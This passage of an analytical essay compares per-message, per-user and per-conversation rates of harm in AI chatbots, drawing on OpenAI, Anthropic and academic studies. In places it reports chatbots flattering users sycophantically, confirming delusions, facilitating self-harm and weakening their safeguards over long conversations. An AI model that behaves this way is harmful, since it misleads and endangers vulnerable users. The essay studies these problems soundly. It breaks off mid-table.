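Some of the disagreement over which average to use comes from different assumptions about cluster size. In *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019) study eBay experiments that randomly assign users to one of two versions of a website. They assume that users of the same type share an underlying rate. Under this assumption, the per-message and user-weighted averages estimate the same number, so the better one is whichever varies less by chance. They derive a compromise that gives each user a weight of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the user's number of observations and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same user. The compromise equals the per-message average when ρ = 0 and the user-weighted average when ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.1, a user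 with 2,000 messages gets less than twice the weight of a user with ten.

If risk changes with use, the compromise no longer estimates either average. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) gives the example of a programme that raises an outcome by 1 for every pupil in a big school and lowers it by 2 for every pupil in a small one. If half the schools are big, the average effect per school is −0.5, but the average effect per pupil is positive if a big school has more than twice as many pupils as a small one. More data would not remove this difference, because the two averages measure different things. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, guidance for trials that randomise whole groups, therefore has investigators decide whether individuals or groups should count equally.

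An analyst can check for informative cluster size by calculating both averages. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* did this for the TRIGGER trial. No formal test existed, so chance could have caused any single gap, but all the differences above 10% were in the same direction, which made chance less likely. For an AI service, the per-message rate minus the user-weighted average equals cov(m, p) ÷ mean(m), where m is the number of messages a user sends and p is that user's risk per message. A large and persistent gap means that risk per message varies with use. A gap of zero is weaker evidence that the risk is the same for all users, because risk can differ between users without rising or falling with the number of messages they send.

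### Rates that fall when nobody is safer

Suppose ten professional users join the invented service and each send 2,000 messages a week, none of which leads to a harmful reply. The service now handles 58,000 messages a week and still produces 3.8 harmful replies. The per-message rate falls by about a third, from 0.010% to 0.0066%, although nobody at risk has become safer. The weekly per-user rate in case A barely changes, from 0.361% to 0.357%. One automated client that sent 20,000 harmless requests a week would lower the per-message rate just as much.

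Many light users can dilute the weekly per-user rate in the same way. If an advertising campaign brought in 1,000 people who each sent one harmless message, the weekly per-user rate in case A would halve to 0.18%, while the per-message rate would fall only slightly, to 0.0097%. Rapid growth in new users therefore makes the per-user rate look better, and growth in heavy professional use makes the per-message rate look better, even though the number of harmful replies stays at 3.8 a week.

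The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that in case C the developer fixes the fault that affected the one heavy user, but the update introduces another fault that produces three harmful replies a week, spread evenly over the 900 light users. The per-message rate falls by a fifth, to 0.0079%, while the weekly per-user rate triples, to 0.30%.

Nie and colleagues have seen the per-message and user-weighted averages disagree in this way at eBay, and cite a similar report from the search company Yandex. They explain it with an invented experiment that has two users in each group:

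| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First type of user | 200 of 300 (67%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Second type of user | 10 of 30 (33%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Pooled observations | 64% | 54% |
| Average of the two users | 50% | 67% |

The rate is higher under the new version for both types of user, yet the pooled rate falls because most of the observations now come from the type with the lower rate. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. If the events were harmful replies, the pooled rate would make the new version look safer, even though both types of user were getting a larger share of harmful replies. Nie and colleagues recommend analysing each type of user separately when the averages conflict. They also suggest watching for differences between the groups in the number of users and observations, which can be an early warning.

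Developers often already have the data to make this comparison. According to *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018), most experiments in which Microsoft's experimentation team randomly assigns users include both user-level and page-level measures.

### What the averages leave undetermined

The two rates can be used with the mean number of messages to work out how often harm repeats. Dividing harmful replies per user by the weekly per-user rate gives the average number of harmful replies per affected user, which is 1.05 in case A, 1.2 in case B and 3.9 in case C. An average near 1 rules out a case like C, where one person gets nearly all the harm.

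A high figure has more than one explanation. The formula for the weekly per-user rate assumes that a user's messages fail independently, but failures may come in runs. Suppose every message in case A is equally risky, but harmful replies always arrive four at a time. The weekly per-user rate is then about 0.09%, almost the same as in case C. In case C, the developer would need to find and help a single person at extreme risk. In this version of case A, any user could be affected, and the developer would need to find out why one harmful reply leads to three more.

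Adding the user-weighted average distinguishes these two cases, since it is 0.01% with runs of four and 0.00019% in case C. But three averages are not enough to work out the individual risks of 1,000 users. Suppose that in each of the three groups, half the users have twice case A's risk per message and the other half have none. The per-message rate and the user-weighted average are still 0.01%, and the weekly per-user rate falls only from 0.36% to 0.34%. Someone who saw only these figures could not tell that 500 users are in no danger, or that five of the heavy users each have a 33% chance of a harmful reply every week.

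Separate rates for light, medium and heavy users would not reveal this split either, because each group's average risk per message is unchanged. To find it, the developer would have to follow individual users long enough to see whether the same people keep getting harmful replies.

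## What do published figures show when both units are given?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) gives both a weekly per-user rate and a per-message rate for three kinds of warning sign in ChatGPT conversations. It describes an update meant to improve the model's replies to people in distress.

| Warning sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
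|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The per-user rate is seven times the per-message rate for psychosis or mania, three times for suicide risk and five times for emotional attachment. The ranking of these categories also depends on the unit, since signs of suicide risk and emotional attachment are equally common per user, but signs of suicide risk are more common per message.

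The figures measure warning signs in users, not failures by ChatGPT. OpenAI calls them initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

### Flagged messages per flagged user

We can calculate the average number of flagged messages per flagged user as we did for the invented service, using the mean of about 26 messages per weekly user from Chatterji and colleagues.

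In OpenAI's figures on suicide, 0.05% of 18 billion weekly messages is 9 million, and 0.15% of 700 million weekly users is 1.05 million, or about 8.6 messages per user. OpenAI rounded its percentages to two decimal places, which matters for percentages this small.

| Warning sign | Flagged messages per flagged user | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 3.7 | 1.7 to 5.9 |
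| Suicide | 8.6 | 7.5 to 9.8 |
| Emotional attachment | 5.1 | 4.1 to 6.2 |

If every flagged message had come from a different person, signs of psychosis or mania would have appeared in about 0.26% of users instead of 0.07%. Unequal use probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Case A in the invented service had the same per-message rate, 0.01%, and very unequal use, but its affected users averaged only 1.05 harmful replies each. On ChatGPT, the signs seem to recur in the same people, as we would expect from a mental state that lasts for hours or weeks. A single conversation about a delusion can also easily contain several flagged messages.

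Most flagged users may still have sent only one flagged message. For example, the average would be 3.7 if 90% of them sent one each and the other 10% sent 28 each, in which case that 10% would account for about three quarters of all flagged messages.

The estimates also combine a mean number of messages from July 2025 with rates from October. If users were averaging 30 messages a week by October, all three estimates would be about 17% higher. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether "messages" includes ChatGPT's replies. If it does, the total and the estimates are about twice as large.

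The suicide estimate has another problem because OpenAI used different definitions for users and messages. The user figure counts only people who showed explicit signs of planning or intent in a conversation. The message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so some of the 9 million messages probably came from people outside the 0.15%. If half the messages did, the estimate would fall from 8.6 to 4.3. The definitions match for psychosis and mania, but the rounding error is largest for that estimate.

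The three categories overlap, since one person can show signs of both suicide risk and emotional attachment. The share of users with any of the signs is therefore between 0.15%, if the categories overlap completely, and 0.37%, the sum of the three user rates.

### How detection errors affect each unit

OpenAI relies on automated detection. In a footnote to its announcement, it explains that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations (recall) means accepting some false alarms, which lower the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe (precision). It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

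Suppose one in 10,000 people has a disease, and a test detects 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy ones. Among a million people, it flags 90 of the 100 who are sick and about 1,000 who are healthy, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are sick, is only about 8%. The share of ChatGPT messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000, but OpenAI didn't publish the precision or recall of its detection system.

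False alarms distort the per-user rate more than the per-message rate. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a user counts as flagged after one flagged message. The false alarms would add 0.001 percentage points to the per-message rate, which is a tenth of the published 0.01%. But the average user sends 26 messages a week, any of which could be wrongly flagged, so about 0.026% of users would have a false alarm. That is about 37% of the published 0.07%.

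A slightly worse detector could produce the entire per-user rate through false alarms alone. At about one false alarm per 37,000 messages, about 0.07% of users would have one each week, even if nobody showed signs of psychosis or mania. The same errors would explain only about 27% of the per-message rate. Heavy users are the most likely to have false alarms. At one false alarm per 100,000 messages, someone who sends 2,000 messages a week has a 2% chance of having one that week.

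Both calculations assume that false alarms occur at random. A novelist writing about a character with paranoid delusions might set off many false alarms in one afternoon but would count as only one flagged user. If false alarms came in groups of four, the one-in-100,000 error rate would add only about 0.006 percentage points to the per-user rate. OpenAI may also use a stricter rule for counting a user than a single flagged message.

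Missed cases have the opposite effect. If the detector misses half of all genuine messages at random, the per-message rate falls by half. A person who sends four such messages has only a 1 in 16 chance of going undetected, so the per-user rate falls much less. But if the detector misses the same people every time, for example because they hint at suicidal thoughts in a way it doesn't recognise, both rates fall together.

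Random false alarms mostly add users with one flagged message each, and random misses remove messages from users who remain flagged. Both errors make the measured number of flagged messages per flagged user too low. Removing the false alarms in the one-in-100,000 example raises the estimate for psychosis and mania from 3.7 to 5.2 messages per user.

### What OpenAI reported about the replies

OpenAI gave relative changes instead of rates for ChatGPT's own behaviour. It estimated that the share of replies that didn't fully comply with its guidelines had fallen by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, 2025. It also reported falls of 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both 65% reductions, so these figures don't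 show how many people received a bad reply.

The percentage reduction per message is also larger than the matching reduction per user. Suppose 10% of replies to suicidal messages were bad before the update and 3.5% were bad afterwards. If failures are independent, someone who sends nine such messages in a week, close to the estimated average, would have had a 61% chance of at least one bad reply before the update and a 27% chance after it. This is a 55% reduction for that person, compared with a 65% reduction per reply.

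OpenAI did publish absolute scores from tests. For example, the new model complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 model. But OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so it would be a mistake to apply the 9% failure rate to the 1.05 million flagged users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports a more recent test, in which newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of replies in simulated conversations about self-harm. It would be a mistake to apply that score to the flagged users too.

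Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge ChatGPT's responses to these kinds of conversation agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Claude conversations without a user count

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. They also looked for conditions that might make this more likely, such as the user being in crisis. All their rates are per conversation.

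| Severe cases | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort the user's view of reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Emotional attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

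In a severe case of reality distortion, Claude might confirm a user's belief that intelligence agencies and relatives are conspiring against them. As with OpenAI's warning signs, the study doesn't establish that harm followed. Sharma and colleagues searched separately for signs that users had adopted a false belief or acted on one, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound because people may act on a conversation without returning to report it.

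The 0.076% for severe reality distortion isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, though the numbers are close. The first is a share of conversations, judged by how the AI behaved, and the second is a share of weekly users, judged by what they wrote.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of at least one kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows about 9.5%), compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses Claude mainly for relationship advice. If each conversation were an independent draw with an 8% chance, that person would have a 57% chance of at least one conversation with this potential in ten.

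Disempowerment potential also rose with the severity of a user's vulnerability and dependency. The same AI model rated both from the same transcript, so part of this association could come from how the model rates emotional conversations. The association also can't show whether one person's risk rises as they become more dependent.

### How many people are 1,140 conversations?

A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion in the sample. These could have come from 1,140 people, or from 114 people with ten cases each. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how many people were affected, because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts not linked by user.

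A later sample suggests how often users appear more than once. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations. If the December sample had the same ratio, its conversations came from about 958,000 users. The share of those users with a severe case would be 0.12% if 1,140 people were affected and 0.012% if 114 were. The published rate of 0.076% per conversation lies between these figures, so the rate per user could be higher or lower.

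The study describes people who consulted Claude compulsively, and they may well have started several conversations in the same week. If they did, the study's confidence intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes that every conversation is independent.

Researchers could not calculate a weekly per-user rate from a sample of conversations even if they knew who had each one. If the sample contained one in ten of the week's conversations, and a user had 20 conversations that week, one of them severe, there would be a 90% chance that the sample left out the severe one. To measure the weekly rate, researchers would have to sample people and examine all of each person's conversations that week.

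The number of cases is also uncertain because an AI model did the rating. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant or in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. In a check on other data, the filtering step wrongly removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If it did the same here, the rate of severe reality distortion would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%.

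False alarms could also have made the figure too high. In the main check of the second step, which used 50 conversations, Opus's ratings matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. The sample contained about 6,000 moderate cases of reality distortion and 1,140 rated severe. If one in ten of the cases rated severe were really moderate, the severe count would fall by 114. If Opus rated one in ten of the truly moderate cases as severe, more than half of the 1,140 could be errors. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule out either possibility.

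Anthropic's summary says that even a very low rate "affects a substantial number of people". This is probably true given how many people use Claude, but the study counted conversations. The paper's own extrapolation is more careful. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, it estimates that 76,000 would have severe reality distortion potential, but not how many people would have them. Anthropic also notes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and that studying users could help it recognise patterns that develop over time.

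Outside researchers have faced the same limit. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received descriptions of common patterns with a count of conversations for each. Every study had its own random sample, so the researchers could not follow users from one study to the next.

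The system protects privacy by discarding any pattern that involves too few accounts. A pattern produced by a handful of very heavy users therefore won't appear in the results, even if they had thousands of conversations. Since the system has to count accounts to apply this rule, Anthropic could probably publish the number of accounts beside the number of conversations for the patterns it does release. Readers could then tell whether a pattern came from 1,140 people or 114.

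### Later figures

Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance comes closer to counting users because it kept only one conversation per user. Someone with 50 conversations in the sample therefore counts no more than someone with one. Heavy users were still more likely to be sampled, so the study's rates fall between a per-conversation rate and a user-weighted average.

About 6% of the conversations asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those, meaning it agreed with or praised the user too readily. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic focused its training on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total. It made up 12% of guidance conversations but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. These rates can't be added to the December series because the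 two studies measured different behaviour and treated repeat users differently.

In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied OpenAI's 2025 rate of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent to 900 million weekly users and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week. When OpenAI published the rate in October 2025, ChatGPT had over 800 million users, according to Sharma and colleagues, which gives about 1.2 million flagged users, including any false alarms. NPR's higher number depends on the rate having stayed the same while ChatGPT's models changed and about 100 million more people joined. If the new users were mostly light users who said little about their mental health, the true total could have barely changed.

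OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, mixes several units. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), average use was under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. A small group could still account for much of the use. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the overall average was 15 minutes, that 2% would account for 24% of the total time.

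The report also says that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Suppose 20 teenagers each see one reminder and stop, while one heavy user sees 20, each in a separate conversation, and ignores them all. The reminder works in half of the 40 conversations and for 20 of the 21 teenagers, but not for the one who uses ChatGPT most.

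## Are heavy and vulnerable users at higher risk, or only more exposed?

A heavy user is someone near the top of the distribution of use. A vulnerable user is someone whose condition or circumstances make a given response more likely to harm them. One person can be both, but a programmer who works with a chatbot all day may be in no particular danger, and someone in a crisis may open it only once. If harm gathers among heavy users, there are three possible explanations:

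- Exposure: heavy users send more messages, and each one carries the same risk as anyone else's.
- Selection: people who are already distressed use chatbots more.
- Causation: heavy use worsens people's state, which makes their later messages riskier.

Case A of the invented service, where every message carried the same risk, was pure exposure.

Developers should respond differently depending on why heavy users experience more harm. If they are only more exposed, making replies safer for everyone protects them most. If heavy use itself causes harm, a limit on daily use could help. If people who are already distressed tend to use the AI more, the same limit might take away something they find useful without reducing their distress.

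The explanations also predict different data:

| Explanation | Heavy users' risk per message | Their state before they started | Effect of making randomly chosen users cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Same as light users' | Same as light users' | Fewer failures, same state |
| Selection | Higher from the start | Worse | Fewer failures, same state |
| Causation | Rises as they use it more | Same as light users' | Fewer failures, better state |

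Random assignment gives the best evidence because chance, rather than a person's state, decides who uses the chatbot less. Without it, researchers can compare people who started in a similar state, but they can't measure everything that might affect both use and well-being.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that combines selection and causation. People with psychiatric diagnoses are lonelier on average, which makes long chatbot conversations more likely. The chatbot tends to agree with them, their beliefs harden, and they bring those beliefs back to the chatbot. To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 short conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This is evidence about how the model adapts to a paranoid user,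 but it can't show how a patient's beliefs would change, because a model played the user.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

The largest study of emotional use by heavy users comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on over 3 million conversations from late 2024 to detect "affective cues", signs that emotion plays a meaningful part in the exchange. A user seeking comfort counts as a cue, and so does ChatGPT calling someone "honey", but neither is a harm in itself.

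The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on even one day joined the heavy group and stayed in it. Some members may therefore have had one very busy day and otherwise used ChatGPT normally.

Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than a random sample of voice users, and triggered some more than twice as often. These rates are shares of conversations, so having more conversations can't explain the difference. Longer conversations might, since they have more chances to include a cue.

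Heavy users also differ widely from each other, which the averages don't show. Phang and colleagues found that most of about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English triggered a given classifier rarely, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the 10% of users with the highest rates triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Users were ranked separately for each classifier, so the people at the top for one cue may not be at the top for another.

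Most heavy users rarely show a given cue, so a developer who saw only the group's average might wrongly conclude that heavy use is moderately risky for everyone.

The study also followed heavy users over time, which is a weak test of whether use makes people more emotionally involved. If it does, their share of conversations with affective cues should rise. Among people with at least 14 days of use, that share mostly stayed flat or fell, and it rose for only a small group. But people joined the heavy group on a day of exceptional use, when they may also have been unusually emotional, so some decline would be likely even if use had no effect. The study also missed any change that happened before they joined. For the few whose share rose, Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives caused the increase.

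The study's comparison of voice and text conversations shows how strong selection can be. In an earlier set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers triggered three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more affective cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people looking for emotional engagement choose voice. The same could be true of people who choose to spend hours with a chatbot.

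### The 28-day trial

That random assignment was part of a joint trial by the two organisations, which recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants received one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three instructions about what to discuss. Only 981 people, or 39%, met the conditions for completing the study, which included filling in all the main surveys and having at least ten conversations. The results therefore exclude anyone who quit, whether because ChatGPT made them feel worse or because they were bored.

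Participants could use their accounts as much as they liked beyond the five minutes. Phang and colleagues divided them into ten equal groups by total usage time. People in the highest groups socialised less by the end and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They also scored higher on problematic use, a measure of addiction-like behaviour. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse the same trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. After adjusting for each person's starting scores, they still find that people who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

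This is evidence against pure exposure, but it doesn't settle whether selection or causation is responsible, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT. Someone who lost a job or a partner in the second week might have talked to it more and also seen fewer people, and their starting scores would not reflect the loss.

In the trial, people who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT more, which is direct evidence of selection, but the correlation was only −0.09, so differences in starting sociability account for less than 1% of the variation in usage time. The correlation between usage time and the change in socialising was larger, at −0.22, so usage time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. These figures are too weak to support Dohnány and colleagues' claim that the most isolated participants drove the bad outcomes in this research. People who started with little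 social contact tended to improve slightly. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean. Someone who fills in the first survey during an unusually lonely week will probably look better a month later whatever they do.

The starting scores also have a weakness, because the researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after participants had already used ChatGPT for a week. If heavy use had made some people dependent during that week, the analysis would count their dependence as preexisting and underestimate the effect of use.

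Random assignment did change usage time indirectly. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people using text. This difference would isolate the effect of time only if the voice affected people solely by increasing their usage time, and a warm, expressive voice could easily affect loneliness in other ways. At equal usage time, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people using text. The study's method of estimating time also probably understates text use, because it captures little of the time people spend composing long messages.

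The trial had no group without a chatbot. After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user 27.65, which would be light use for many people who depend on a chatbot for company. The trial therefore couldn't have detected harm that begins at two or three hours a day.

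### The same trial by message and by conversation

Phang and colleagues report the share of conversations that contain an affective cue, while Fang and colleagues calculate the share of messages that do. The trial produced 31,857 conversations and more than 300,000 messages, or about ten messages per conversation.

In the trial, Phang and colleagues marked a whole conversation if even one message in it contained an emotional cue. Long conversations therefore had more chances to be marked, just as heavy users have more chances to count towards a weekly per-user rate. Heavy users in the trial tended to have longer conversations, so their per-conversation rate would be higher even if their per-message rate were the same as everyone else's.

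Phang and colleagues checked whether conversation length explained the difference between heavy and light users by calculating how often a cue would appear in a fixed number of messages drawn from each conversation. The most active groups scored relatively lower after this adjustment, but the overall pattern was similar. Length therefore explains part of the difference, and the rest suggests that heavy users' messages were more emotional.

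The results on well-being don't depend on whether harms are counted per user or per interaction, because loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use are all measured by questionnaires that give each person one score. In the papers, longer use goes with worse scores on these measures. The papers differ mainly in method. Phang and colleagues compare the change in each tenth of participants and find the clearest changes at the top. Fang and colleagues fit a line through everyone, which lets them adjust for age, gender and starting scores but makes it harder to see whether the harm is confined to a few people.

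### Does use change people?

A randomized experiment provides a better test of causation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week study in which researchers randomly assigned people to AI systems that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking systems increased every measure of attachment, and the effect was greatest at moderate levels of relationship-seeking. Because assignment was random, people's existing tendency to form attachments can't explain the difference.

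Distress at being separated from the AI rose by about 1.9 percentage points a week across all versions. It rose by another 0.6 points a week for each step up the study's scale of relationship-seeking, although this extra rise was only just statistically significant. So contact with some chatbots changes people within a month. But the experiment randomised the AI's personality, not the hours of use, so it can't show that using the same chatbot twice as much makes someone more attached.

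Longer studies have to let people choose how they use AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with AI characters, then surveyed them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. A year is long enough for slow effects to appear, and measuring people twice lets researchers account for their earlier state. But this design doesn't rule out selection, because a divorce between the two surveys could both increase companion use and lower well-being.

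Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and adjusts the results, but it relies on assumptions about why people leave. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the main analysis counted their use as zero. If some of them stopped because their lives had improved, continued use would look harmful even if it had no effect. The results were consistent among the 331 people who still used chatbots, which makes this less of a concern.

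Clinical evidence is more limited. A 2026 review of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health (cited in Moore, Anthis and colleagues, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). All of them were already psychiatric patients, so the review shows that vulnerable people can have bad experiences, but not how often chatbots make people ill.

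Vulnerable users could also face a higher risk because the chatbot treats them differently. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 110 people who talked weekly with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 for four weeks. They grouped participants by depression, anxiety and loneliness, and found that the chatbot asked people at high psychological risk fewer follow-up questions. It also asked distressed users fewer questions as the weeks went by. Asking fewer questions is very different from giving harmful replies, and Chu and colleagues call the comparison between groups exploratory. But if the finding holds up, two people who send the same number of messages may face different risks per message, partly because of how the chatbot responds to them.

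### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues started instead with people who had already reported psychological harm from chatbots. They collected chat logs from 19 people through a survey and a support organisation called the Human Line Project. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Some participants believed they had made scientific discoveries such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

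The logs contain 391,562 messages, from both users and chatbots, in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation was 14 messages long, but the mean was about 82 because some were very long. One person's log supplied 31% of all the messages. An AI model flagged 81 messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and two of the researchers read each one and confirmed 69.

That is about 0.02% of messages, less than half the 0.05% OpenAI reports for ChatGPT as a whole. Someone comparing only these two rates would conclude that a group of people who had suffered serious harm, including one who died, was at lower risk of suicide than ordinary users.

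The comparison is poor for several reasons. OpenAI counts implicit signs of suicidal thinking, while Moore and colleagues counted explicit statements and accepted only messages that the AI model scored at least 9 out of 10. They checked the messages it flagged but not all the others, so they may have missed some. Their total includes the chatbot's replies, but OpenAI's may not. The 19 people volunteered because of what had happened to them, so they don't represent heavy users, vulnerable users or any other population.

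Even with identical definitions, the size of these logs would lower the rate. If users wrote half of the messages, the rate per user message would be about 0.035%. If the person with the largest log had sent none of the 69 messages, leaving that person out would raise that rate to about 0.05%, the same as OpenAI's figure, without any change in anyone's condition. A person who writes about suicide 20 times and about physics 60,000 times has a very low per-message rate but may still be in serious danger.

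Counting people gives a very different result. Three of the 19, or 16%, sent at least five messages expressing suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's weekly rate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is 0.15% of users, about one hundredth of that. This comparison isn't fair either, since many of the logs cover a year or more and OpenAI's figure covers one week. But the difference is at least in the direction we would expect for people who had come forward to report serious harm.

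The choice of which event to count matters as much as whether to count users or messages. On average, 15.5% of a participant's messages showed delusional thinking, with each participant weighted equally so that the largest log doesn't dominate. These people stand out immediately by that measure. A monitoring system that looked only for suicidal messages would have missed most of what was going wrong, whether it counted messages or users.

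The logs also offer some evidence about risk per message once a person is in crisis. Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after roughly seven of the 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, or about 10%. That rate would be alarming, but it is very uncertain. The researchers checked every suicidal message themselves but relied on the AI model to label most of the replies. In a small validation sample, human reviewers agreed with the model on only three of the ten replies it had labelled as facilitating self-harm.

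None of this shows that heavy use caused the harm. Everyone in the study had been harmed, so it has no comparison group, and we can't tell from the logs how many people exchanged 100,000 messages with a chatbot without being harmed. Moore and colleagues also found that some kinds of message, such as declarations of romantic interest, tended to come before longer conversations, but they stress that this is a correlation.

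### Why heavy use is a poor proxy for vulnerability

Many heavy users appear to be competent people doing ordinary work. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active Bing Copilot users did more programming than light users and seemed to complete more of their tasks. Sharma and colleagues rarely found disempowerment potential in Claude conversations about software. This evidence is indirect because neither study measured the mental health of individual heavy users, but it is consistent with the voice study, where most heavy users rarely triggered a given classifier.

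Phang and colleagues nevertheless found that total usage time predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor they examined. The results are compatible because heavy use means different things in different settings. Among trial participants who could choose their topics, the share of casual conversation and small talk grew with usage. These heavy users were more like people looking for company than people writing software, so the trial is weak evidence about a programmer who spends six hours a day with a coding assistant.

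Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which deeply involved players had better psychological outcomes than lonely people who played more casually. They conclude that high usage alone can't explain chatbot users' outcomes. In their own trial, the people who were lonely at the end were mostly those who had been lonely at the start.

Heavy use can be a poor way to identify vulnerable people even when the two are linked. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 50 of whom are vulnerable. Ten of those 50 are heavy users, as are 90 of the other 950, so vulnerable people are about twice as likely as others to be heavy users. A safeguard that applied only to heavy users would reach ten vulnerable people and miss the other 40, and it would also apply to 90 people who didn't need it.

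Some of those 40 might have very short records. Five of the 19 logs Moore and colleagues collected consist of a single conversation, and the shortest has only 125 messages. People may not have shared everything, so their real use could have been much heavier. But a company that counted only messages on its own service would see the same short record and have no reason to look at that person more closely.

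## Do failures become more likely in long sessions?

In the invented examples so far, each user had a fixed chance of failure per message, but that chance may rise as a conversation goes on. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025) quotes OpenAI admitting this about ChatGPT. The chatbot might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its safeguards.

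If risk rises with length, an average dominated by short conversations understates the risk in long ones. Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations of 10 messages each and 10 conversations of 200 messages each in a week, for a total of 12,000 messages. The table compares a constant chance of failure with one that jumps after a conversation's 100th message.

| | Constant chance | Rising chance |
|---|---|---|
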